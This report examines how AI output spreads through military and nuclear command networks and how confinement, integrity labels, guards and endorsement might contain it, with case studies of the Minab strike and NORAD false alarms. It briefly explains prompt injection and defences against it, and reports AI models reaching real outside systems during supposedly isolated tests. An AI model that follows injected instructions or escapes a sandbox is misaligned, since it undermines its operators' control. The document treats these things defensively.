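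Other routes depend on people. The ship report traveled as an ordinary document. A spoken briefing omits even more of the history, because an officer with five minutes will give the conclusion and leave out how an analyst reached it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford, says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) that bad intelligence officers have always failed to brief the uncertainty about where their data came from. She says AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the data's origin.

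AI also arrives inside purchased software. Maven Smart System uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarize relevant documents (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). An inventory that lists Maven as one component would omit the second company's model inside it. In the war with Iran, Maven also combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and intercepted communications into a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An officer looking at that picture can't easily tell which symbols came from a classifier and which from a person.

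A command has the least control over open sources, because they may contain AI-made text or images before any analyst collects them. Shanahan warns that an adversary could fabricate audio or video of a leader making statements in a crisis, or use language models to write disinformation that manipulates the indicators used for strategic warning. An agency that had banned AI from its own offices would still take in this material. It cannot inventory the software outsiders use, so the map can only mark open-source collection as a place where AI output of unknown origin may enter.

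Each of Shanahan's four indirect risks affects what a mapper has to record. Cascading errors and emergent behavior (unprogrammed results of components interacting) require the mapper to note wherever one model's output becomes another's input, because tests of either model alone may not reveal what the two will do together. AI in adjacent systems means the map has to extend well beyond systems with "nuclear" in their names, and language models mean it has to include office tools with no military function. For AI agents, the mapper has to record what the software can access, since its usual behavior may be a poor guide to what it does next.

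He wants the resulting assessments to cover influences from the most likely to the most dangerous, and to go to senior civilian and military leaders. He does not expect them to be complete. He writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises are crucial but insufficient.

### Nuclear and conventional systems on one map

Mapping the nuclear systems first and adding the rest later would have been more practical a generation ago. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can JADC2 Help the Air Force Build a New Nuclear Command* quotes Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who was responsible for nuclear matters on the US Air Force staff, recalling in July 2024 that when he was a lieutenant the service had "a completely separate NC3 system" from its conventional one.

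The Pentagon now intends to join them. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is its strategy for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3, but *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Arms Control Association, 2024) notes that this is to happen where "appropriate".

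This makes sense because a message to a missile crew needs another way through if the first fails. Early in Gebara's career, the Air Force could put an expensive satellite into a high orbit and stop worrying about it because no one could attack it, but now an enemy might. Gebara expects much less automation in nuclear command than in conventional command, but the sensors and networks they share can still carry the output of whatever automation the conventional side adopts.

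Someone who maps only the links in daily use will miss the backup routes that become active when the main route fails, which is most likely to happen in a war. Official descriptions of NC3 don't solve this. Shanahan complains that even the fullest of them leave out a "staggering number" of other networks, platforms and sensors that feed the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it.

The number of possible links also makes mapping difficult. Among 200 systems there are 39,800 possible one-way links, since each system could supply any of the 199 others. Most of those links don't exist, but somebody has to rule them out.

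An enemy's conventional and nuclear systems can also be entangled. The Arms Control Association warns that planning software with poor code or incomplete training data could understate the risk of escalation and lead a command to strike facilities that serve the other side's nuclear forces. The enemy might see the strike as the start of an attack on its deterrent. AI in a conventional planning tool that no one lists as a nuclear system would then have influenced another country's nuclear decision.

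### A worked example

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by arrows. Here a node is a sensor, a program, a document or a meeting, and an arrow means that one node supplies information to another. As an example, an invented command system has ten nodes, two of which are AI components, an image classifier and a summarizer.

| Non-AI node | Takes information from | Can AI reach it? | After two cuts |
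|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Its own detectors | No | No |
| Radar | Its own detectors | No | No |
| Track database | Image classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence report | AI summarizer | Yes | Yes |
| Operations picture | Track database | Yes | Yes |
| Warning assessment | Satellite, radar, track database, intelligence report | Yes | No |
| Advisers' briefing | Operations picture, intelligence report | Yes | Yes |
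| Decision conference | Warning assessment, advisers' briefing | Yes | Yes |

An analyst can find which nodes AI output reaches by marking the two AI components, then marking every node that receives an arrow from a marked one, and repeating until no new nodes are marked. The first round adds the track database and the intelligence report, the second adds the operations picture, the warning assessment and the briefing, and the third adds the decision conference. AI output reaches six of the eight non-AI nodes, all except the satellite and the radar.

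Suppose the command cuts the arrows that run into the warning assessment from the track database and the intelligence report. The assessment then rests on the satellite and the radar alone, and its writers can truthfully certify that it contains no AI output. But the leader at the conference still receives AI output through the briefing. Two of the original four paths from an AI component to the conference remain. One runs from the classifier through the track database, the operations picture and the briefing. The other runs from the summarizer through the intelligence report and the briefing.

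Cutting both arrows into the briefing would close those paths, but it would leave the advisers with nothing to say, because this briefing has no other sources. The command could instead disconnect the classifier and the summarizer at their outputs. That takes two cuts instead of four and removes AI output from the whole graph, but it also loses any benefit the two programs provided. A real briefing would have more sources, but the command would still have to choose between losing information and letting AI influence the briefing.

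Two systems remain connected on the map when a person relays information between them. The Arms Control Association proposes that states separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, and require a human to translate the output of one into input for the other. This "firebreak" could prevent several kinds of accident, especially those in which a false alarm triggers an automatic response. But information still passes from warning to authorization, and if the translator believes a false alarm, the error reaches the authorization system.

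The graph also shows how one error can seem corroborated. If the classifier mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher, the launcher appears in both the warning assessment and the briefing. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting.

An arrow shows only that influence is possible. The summarizer may have been accurate, or the officer who received its summary may have ignored it. Marking everything the arrows reach therefore overstates AI's part, and in a large network the marks may cover nearly every node, leaving the map of little help to a commander. Integrity labels, which travel with data and show how far to trust it, can add some of the missing detail. Still, it is safer to draw too many arrows than too few, because a missing arrow can make a certificate false, while an extra one only wastes some of an inspector's time.

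### How complete the lists are

There is little public evidence about American inventories of AI, and it does not suggest that a complete one exists. Even the number of systems to search is approximate. The Federation of American Scientists workshop used a figure of more than 200 NC3 programs, while Gebara spoke of "several hundred nodes". The two figures may count different things, but an inventory of AI needs a settled list of the systems that might contain it.

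The unsettled definition of AI also complicates an inventory. The workshop counted rule-based software as AI and found AI already present in early warning. Three months after its report, Shanahan, who apparently did not count such software, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. An inventory office using the workshop's definition would list AI in early warning, while one using Shanahan's might list none.

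Outside NC3, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investments in the allied version of JADC2 and measure progress (cited in Fujimoto and Benz). The recommendation concerns the network rather than the AI connected to it, but a department that needs such a framework for the network as a whole will probably struggle to identify which AI tools feed it.

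Workshop attendees, who included officials from the executive branch and Congress, knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing a proposal to add AI to NC3, or for comparing it with a change that doesn't use AI. For example, a change of doctrine might give a president more time to decide, with less risk than adding AI.

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a standard framework that would fill part of this gap. It would cover AI in NC3 and in the upkeep of the warhead stockpile. Strategic Command, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. The memo also proposes bringing DARPA and the AI office into the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates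 the nuclear arsenal between the Pentagon and the Energy Department.

The framework would include three kinds of tests. Evaluators would measure how often a model confabulates (confidently presents false content) on data similar to what it would handle in service. They would watch operators use the system when tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they defer to it too readily. Teams playing the enemy would attack the system and its operators together.

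These tests would help a commander judge how much to trust a given component. But the memo doesn't propose tracing where the component's output goes, and its scope would exclude a chatbot at Special Operations Command. The lack of tracing is odd, since the memo reports General Cotton's view that research must map the "unintended pathways" AI could introduce into nuclear decisions. A map would also identify the components whose output reaches the most important decisions, so evaluators with limited time could test those first.

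### Agents that choose their own sources

A map drawn in advance stays accurate only if the connections between systems don't change. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, extracted 240 established testing and evaluation practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions that these methods make about the system under test, all of which AI agents weaken. One is that the system has a fixed set of connections to other systems.

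In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a group of warships' shared picture of the surrounding sea, using surface radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. When the picture has a gap, the agent decides which source would best fill it and queries that source. An inspector who watched the agent for a day could list the sources it used that day, but the next day it might fill a different gap by consulting an allied reporting network whose own AI no one on the ships has heard of.

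The worked example changes in the same way if an agent replaces the summarizer. Suppose the agent may query any database its user can open. When it consults the track database, the classifier's mistakes can reach the intelligence report by a new path. If the command also lets the agent write notes into an archive that the warning staff read, AI output reaches the warning assessment again, even though both cuts are still in place.

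Memory complicates the map further because an agent that keeps notes between sessions can carry a mistaken conclusion from one watch to the next, and its output can depend partly on sources it read earlier. Agents that delegate work to other agents often pass the results along in ordinary language. Richard and colleagues note that the set of platforms, databases and tools an agent uses can grow beyond the certified configuration after deployment.

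A cautious way to map an agent's connections is to draw an arrow to the agent from every source it has permission to read, and from the agent to every place it has permission to write. The map stays accurate until someone changes the permissions, but if the agent has broad access, it connects almost everything to almost everything. Agent Network, the Pentagon project whose agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously, will have this problem unless its managers keep each agent's access narrow.

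Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from the properties of agents and published descriptions of test methods. They ran no trials, and classified programs may already handle some of the problems. But their point about connections doesn't depend on a trial, because an agent that selects its sources while running will by design make connections that no earlier map could include.

### The school in Minab

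On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while a July letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) put the toll at more than 150 civilians, most of them children. According to news reports, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, but the military has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

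The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it had an outdoor play area by 2017, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current. The DIA's data still showed the building as part of a military installation.

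One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. The GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and the automated replacement is years behind schedule.

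Officers at Central Command then used the outdated DIA data to create coordinates for the strike, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which cites reporting on the preliminary inquiry. They reportedly did not check the data against current imagery, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts about out-of-date intelligence and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

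None of these steps requires AI. An old label passed from a database to a set of coordinates to an approved target, and each office treated the previous one's work as current. Any other command that consulted the same entry would also have seen a naval facility. The correction existed, but only in a tool that did not feed any other system. Cutting links to contain AI carries the same risk, because it stops corrections as well as errors.

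The evidence about AI's part is uneven:

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| US forces used Maven, with Claude inside it, to suggest and rank targets in the campaign | Strong: several news organizations' sources, and a Pentagon official's public account of Maven's use |
| Outdated DIA data led to the school's coordinates | Fairly strong: the preliminary inquiry, as reporters describe it |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Anonymous sources who spoke to CNN |
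| Maven or Claude selected or recommended this building | Not shown |
| The pace that AI made possible caused reviewers to miss the error | Alleged and plausible, but no published finding |

A former senior defense official cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, because the United States had been developing targets in Iran for decades and this one was probably already on a list. Albergotti's sources go further and blame human analysts. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a simple internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system told to search, but it doesn't show that the tools in use that day would have caught the mistake, and they evidently did not prevent it.

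The charge about pace is harder to dismiss. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. People familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have received a fresh review at that speed. An AI system could therefore have contributed to the strike without producing any false statement about the school. But commanders can also rush without AI, and the public record does not show how much of the pace was due to AI.

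Palantir later upgraded Maven to re-review the underlying intelligence before making recommendations, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by Keating. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such a check could have identified the school if it compared the entry with recent imagery or business listings, but consulting only the same database would have returned the same naval facility. Shanahan told the Post that "feeding current and accurate data into your model is your biggest challenge".

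The upgrade also adds an AI component that needs its own entry in the inventory. Its output affects which targets people re-examine and which they let through, and its approval could make a tired reviewer less likely to look.

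## Building a boundary that holds

Once staff have mapped where AI output goes, they have to choose which connections to cut and then make sure nothing still gets through them. Computer scientists began working on this problem in the 1970s, partly for the US Air Force, which wanted to run programs of different secrecy levels on one machine. Their definitions predate modern AI, but they apply to any component its users can't fully trust.

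### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. The program might pass the data to its owner. Confining the program means constraining it while it runs so that it can send information only to the customer who called it.

The program could leak data in obvious ways, such as saving it in a file, sending it in a message, or keeping it until the program's owner next calls it. Other routes are harder to notice. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the program could encode data in the amount charged. It could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and a second program could read the data from changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes like this last one covert channels, because nobody intended them to carry information.

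Lampson's rule is that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. If a military command confines a chatbot that uses a search tool, it must also confine or vouch for the search tool and whatever the search tool calls. The simplest rule would forbid a confined program to call any other program, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even an ordinary request to the operating system can leak something.

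Lampson was trying to stop theft. He set aside the danger that the program would do its job badly, because he saw no general technical remedy short of certifying the program, and because the customer would at least have the wrong answers as evidence. For AI in a command system, wrong answers are the main danger, and a confined chatbot could give them to its authorized user without leaking any secrets. They are also easy to miss. The false report about the Chinese ship looked like any other report.

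### Integrity levels

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the Air Force, addressed how to protect programs and data from sabotage. Military secrecy rules let information flow only toward more secret levels, so a secret file may take in unclassified material but not the reverse. Biba proposed giving every program and file an integrity level too, based on how much damage its sabotage could do to national security. His example was a database of interstate transport routes that logistics programs would depend on in an emergency. Anyone may read it but very few people should be able to change it, which a secrecy level can't express.

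Each program or file x has an integrity level i(x). Under Biba's strict policy, a program p may read a file f only if i(f) ≥ i(p), and may change f only if i(f) ≤ i(p). If the missile-warning software has level 3 and an AI summarizer has level 1, the warning software can't read the summaries, and the summarizer can't write into the warning files. The summaries can't reach the warning software through other programs either, because each step can only keep information at the same level or move it to a lower one.

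Integrity rules conflict with the secrecy rules that govern how military networks connect. A nuclear command network holds some of the most secret data, so secrecy rules let almost anything in and very little out. Integrity rules require the opposite for a system that many people rely on and few should influence. A network ranked highest for both secrecy and integrity could exchange nothing with the networks below it. Because secrecy rules let data in so freely, proof that a network obeys them is no evidence that it keeps out AI output.

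*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave a general scheme that covers both kinds of rule. It has a set of classes, a relation A → B meaning that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operation A ⊕ B that gives the class of information made by combining the two. This class, called the join, is the lowest class that information from both A and B may flow into. Under suitable assumptions, the classes form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

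To apply this to AI, a command could use two classes, "clear" for material without AI output and "AI" for the rest. Information could flow from clear to AI but not from AI to clear. Combining the two classes would give AI (clear ⊕ AI = AI), so a forty-page assessment containing one sentence from a language model would belong to the AI class. A finer version would use the set of AI components that contributed to the material as its class, so a report that drew on an image classifier and a summarizer would carry both names.

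Denning also showed that information can flow into a variable even when the program doesn't change it. For example, if b starts at 1 and the program runs "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who later finds that b is still 1 learns that a was not 0. She called this an implicit flow.

AI can have the same effect in a command post. Suppose a classifier holds back incoming messages it rates as unimportant. The duty officer reads only messages that people wrote, so a system that labels only AI-written text would label none of them, although the classifier determined which ones reached the officer. Under Denning's rule, the whole queue belongs to the AI class, even when it is empty.

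### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines security as noninterference, meaning that nothing one party does can change what another sees. This definition covers every route through the system by which the first could affect what the second sees, including routes the designers forgot to list.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, gives the definition in symbols, which a slightly simpler notation can express. Let α be a sequence of actions by everyone who uses the system, human or machine. Let purge(α, B) be the same sequence after deleting every action by parties that must not affect B. Let out(α, b) be what B sees on taking an action b, such as opening a report, after the sequence α. The system is secure for B if, for every α and every b,

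out(α, b) = out(purge(α, B), b).

This means B must see exactly the same thing whether the system runs with the AI component or with all the component's actions deleted, whatever else has happened. A missile-warning desk and a chatbot on an unconnected network could meet this condition, at least at the level of the computers.

AI can satisfy noninterference only toward people it does not serve. Let B be the chatbot's own user. The equation then requires the user to see the same screen whether or not the chatbot has produced anything, for every question and every history. But a useful chatbot must change what its user sees at least once, and a single change breaks the equation.

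People who don't use the chatbot may still rely on someone who does. If an analyst uses the chatbot and the warning desk reads the analyst's reports, deleting the chatbot's answers can change what the desk sees by changing those reports. Under the original definition, the command must give up either the chatbot or the analyst.

Rushby's version allows information to pass from one party to another only through a named intermediary. In one of his examples, messages leave a secure site only through an encryption device, except for their address headers, which go through a bypass. In another, a trusted "downgrader" is the only route from a secret level to a less secret one. A command could put a reviewer in that position, so that AI output reaches a warning assessment only after the reviewer has acted on it.

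Even specialists found this hard to define correctly. Goguen and Meseguer recognized that their first attempt was wrong, and Rushby argued that a later theorem by two other researchers was also wrong. He had a computer check his own proof. The proof can guarantee that nothing goes around the intermediary, but Rushby treats what the intermediary must do as a separate problem, so a boundary built this way still depends on how well the intermediary reviews what passes through it.

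### Why systems rely on endorsement

Biba also considered a more permissive rule, which he called the low-water mark. A program p may read any file f, but if i(f) is lower than the program's own integrity level i(p), i(p) drops to i(f). In one variant, the levels of the files it changes drop in the same way. Levels never rise, and Biba warned that careless use would bring every program and file down to the lowest level that any of them had touched.

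This could happen quickly to intelligence reports. Suppose one source document in ten contains AI output, and each report draws on five documents picked at random. The chance that a report has no AI label is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If each report in the next round draws on five of those, the chance falls to 7 percent. After a third round, about two reports in a million still have no label. Analysts don't choose their sources at random, but they do write reports from other reports, often more than three rounds deep.

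A label that appears on everything can't help a commander decide which reports to doubt. If the command also forbids the warning staff to read labeled material, there will soon be nothing they are allowed to read.

A command also can't determine the integrity label only from what a program has read. A program can't leak a secret it has never seen, but it can introduce a falsehood without reading one, a distinction made in Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity*. A language model that receives only verified documents may still invent a ship's cargo, so the model itself needs a low integrity level, whatever the quality of its sources.

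Working systems therefore need a way to raise labels as well as lower them. Endorsement is a check, by a person or a machine, after which staff treat less trusted data as trusted. One policy in Biba's report depends on a similar check. It lets a program read material of any level but makes the program responsible for validating it. Once a command allows endorsement, the strength of its boundary depends on how many errors the check catches.

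Suppose AI tools produce 1,000 items a day and 2 percent are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of those 20 errors miss 2. Now suppose the command expands its use of AI to 10,000 items a day, and the reviewers, with more to read, catch only 70 percent of the 200 errors. They miss 60. Undetected errors have grown thirtyfold while volume has grown tenfold.

The catch rate is lower because reviewers have less time for each item. At three minutes an item, 1,000 items take 50 hours, a day's work for about seven people. If the same seven people have to review 10,000 items in a day, they have 18 seconds for each. Their approval looks the same as before, but an approved item is now three times as likely to be wrong (60 in 9,860, against 2 in 982, if they never reject a correct one).

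A better model helps less than one might hope. If the error rate fell from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the 10,000 items would still contain 20 errors. Reviewers would miss 2 of them if they caught 90 percent, and 6 if they caught 70 percent.

The same staff can review items more carefully if the command endorses fewer of them. Perhaps only 300 of the 10,000 items are candidates for a nuclear assessment. Seven reviewers could spend ten minutes on each. If they caught 90 percent of the errors, about three errors would get through every five days. The other 9,700 items would keep their AI labels, and people could use them for work where a mistake does less harm. The command would need a reasonably accurate map of AI outputs to know which items are going where.

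### Links, guards and certificates

The oldest practical barrier is a separate network, with no cable or radio link to the one where AI runs. This stops a program from reaching the other side on its own, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying in a printed report or a memory stick, or an officer from repeating what a chatbot wrote.

Separation also has drawbacks. Before NORAD had Pathfinder, its separate systems prevented staff from seeing the whole picture, as Mishra and Reiner explain. Strategic Command wants to pool its data too. In Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024), General Cotton describes data as a potential "communal asset" and complains of "disparate data formats" that slow its centralization. But those incompatible formats also keep some AI output from spreading, so replacing them would remove an unplanned barrier.

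A one-way link, or data diode, lets information travel in only one direction. One common design is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can reverse it. If the link points out of the warning network, NORAD can share radar tracks with an intelligence center that uses many AI tools and receive nothing back. An inward link, which secrecy rules would favor, protects the warning network's secrets but lets in AI output along with other data. In either direction, the sender gets no acknowledgment, so it can't tell whether a message arrived.

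Where information has to travel both ways, the military uses guards. A guard is a computer between two networks that inspects every message and passes only those that meet its rules. It can reject a message that has the wrong file type, lacks a classification mark or contains a coordinate outside the permitted range. But these checks don't detect a false sentence in the correct format.

Restricting the format further can reduce what an AI component can convey. Lampson noted that a sufficiently standardized bill could leak only a few bits or tens of bits. Similarly, a component that must choose one of 16 categories conveys at most 4 bits per message, since 2⁴ = 16. It can't add an invented detail, a persuasive phrase or a hidden instruction to another program. However, it can still choose the wrong category, and even a one-bit error, such as "launch" instead of "no launch", could start a war.

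Certification checks the software itself. The US Air Force certifies equipment and software before they may be used with nuclear weapons, and for the most critical functions it has people independent of the developer analyze the code. This analysis suits rule-based programs, which an analyst can follow line by line. Denning proposed checking a program's information flows before it runs to guarantee that it contains no forbidden ones. She also noted that a hardware fault can make a certified program insecure, a limit that turned out to matter at NORAD.

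Reading a language model's code doesn't explain its answers, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers. Retraining changes those numbers, so a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. Certifiers also examine only the software that a command proposes to put into a nuclear system, so they never review a chatbot in an intelligence office.

### Rules for agents

AI agents make these barriers harder to maintain because they choose their own sources and tools. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Training a model to ignore such instructions reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Some researchers therefore use ordinary software around the model to enforce information-flow rules from the 1970s.

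*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent between two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents but cannot use tools. A conventional interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and refuses any action that the security policy forbids. The protected system completed 77 percent of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent.

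Costa, Köpf, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach secrecy and integrity labels to the data an agent handles and combine them much as Denning did. They also slow the spread of low labels by letting the planning model store an untrusted result in a variable and pass it along without reading it. Since the result hasn't influenced the plan, the plan keeps its higher label.

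With a design like these, a contact from an unfamiliar allied network would carry a low integrity label when it reached the agent that fills gaps in a group of warships' picture of the sea. The agent could show the contact to an officer, but the surrounding software would not write it into an archive that the nuclear warning staff read, regardless of the model's judgment.

Neither design ensures that the content is true. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude attacks that change only the text of an answer, such as a document that causes the model to summarize it wrongly. This gap is modest for an agent that sends payments, but a wrong summary is the main risk for one that writes intelligence summaries. These designs can control where an agent's output goes and what the agent may do, but they leave the accuracy of its reports to endorsement.

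### The NORAD false alarms

Two separate failures in NORAD's computer system caused false warnings of missile attack between November 1979 and June 1980. Neither failure involved AI in the modern sense. In both cases, a connection that NORAD's staff thought harmless carried false data to people who had to act on it.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) and a later Archive summary. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display, and from there to the Pentagon's command center and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

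The false attack was convincing because experts had designed it to resemble a real one. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and missile silos, and that it didn't look like a local fault because it appeared at several command posts. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). Six minutes passed before the lack of satellite confirmation changed the assessment. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

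After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. It might have been human error, computer error or both. Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

Another well-known part of the story is doubtful. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned of 2,200 incoming missiles from a 3 a.m. phone call and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call canceled the alarm. Gates linked this to the exercise data, but the time and the number look more like the false alarm of 3 June 1980, which did happen at night and put twos where there should have been zeros.

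That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., when SAC's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft anyway and had them start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter from Defense Secretary Harold Brown, reports that SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes, and that the Pentagon's showed 200 after twelve minutes and later 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The Pentagon's duty officer ended the emergency conference 32 minutes after the first false display.

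The fault was in a device that turned NORAD's data into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check that the lines worked, using the format of a real attack warning with zeros for the number of missiles. A 46-cent integrated circuit failed and began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the people best placed to spot the error never saw it. The same device had sent false missile counts to two command posts on 28 May, but the counts vanished after about six seconds and nobody raised an alert.

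After the 3 June alarm, NORAD added a software check to catch any repeat of the error. On 6 June it ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. False warnings went out again despite the new check, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated and concluded in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the country had not been close to nuclear war. The crews had doubted the warnings within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. But the scholar Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarizes, thought the same errors could have led to something worse during a political crisis or a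 Soviet missile test.

The senators' reasons are also a warning about AI. The chip's errors were easy to recognize because they were random, whereas a language model's errors are usually plausible. If several command posts read the same summary, they will all see the same mistake. The crews also had time to look, because their job was very different from endorsing 10,000 items. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, NORAD's staff held 3,850 conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, roughly seven a day, and 147 of those concerned possible threats to North America.

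GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) and the senators' report describe what NORAD and SAC changed:

| Change | What it was meant to stop |
|---|---|
| A separate test center, built for $16 million | Exercise data entering the live warning computers |
| Line-check messages with no space for missile counts | A corrupted zero becoming an attack |
| Software that compares each outgoing message with the original data | Errors introduced while formatting a message |
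| A screen at NORAD showing what other posts receive | NORAD being the last to know about its own false warning |
| SAC duty officers comparing NORAD's data with direct sensor data, in most conditions | Crews starting engines on one faulty source |

The test center was a good response to a failure that nobody could explain, because it kept exercise data off the live system whether a person or a computer had caused the original mistake. Changing the line-check message was cheaper and just as sensible, since a message that only tests a line doesn't need a field that can announce an attack. The weakness in 1980 was in formatting and transmission, so certifying the software that analyzed the sensor data would not have found it.

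GAO's 1985 testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reported that false events had continued after these changes, and that NORAD had added backup systems but still used incompatible computers.

### When isolation fails

A test system protects the live system only if the two are isolated from each other. In 2026, models from several AI laboratories reached real outside systems during tests that the testers believed were isolated. In Anthropic's cases, a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026).

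A network diagram that shows no link between two systems records what somebody intended, but the systems may still be connected. To check, staff have to try to send data across the boundary from the inside, and repeat the test after every repair, upgrade or change of supplier. NORAD's first fix in June 1980 seemed adequate for three days, until the fault returned.

Because a boundary may fail, a command should also limit how much damage one failure can do. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, takes this idea from nuclear forces and applies it to AI systems that pass on orders. In a human army, a false or illegal order has to get past many officers and soldiers, some of whom may question, delay or refuse it. If obedient software replaces them, a hacker, a plotter or a malfunctioning model at the top could direct the whole force. Torges proposes limiting how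 much of the force any one node can reach and ensuring the nodes don't share a single vulnerability.

Both limits are necessary. Suppose a hundred command programs each control one percent of a drone fleet. Someone who takes over one program gets one percent of the drones. But if all hundred run the same model and it has a remotely exploitable flaw, an attacker may get the entire fleet. Torges expects commanders to accept such limits more readily than checks on their own orders, since the limits protect their control. But he also expects the search for cheaper and more capable forces to favor fewer nodes that each control more.

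The same reasoning applies to reports. A summarizer can mislead the intelligence desk that uses it and that desk's readers. If every desk uses the same one, a commander can receive the same error from all of them at once. A command could limit how many desks use any one model, and require some of the offices behind a nuclear assessment to use different software or none.

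## Keeping warnings independent of one another

Missile warning has long guarded against false alarms by confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, a practice called dual phenomenology. In the United States, satellites detect the infrared glow of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile itself. The same thing rarely causes a false alarm in both. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon and its operators received a warning of missiles, but the moon has no exhaust plume for a satellite to detect. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as American launches, which radar could have checked because clouds don't return a missile's echo.

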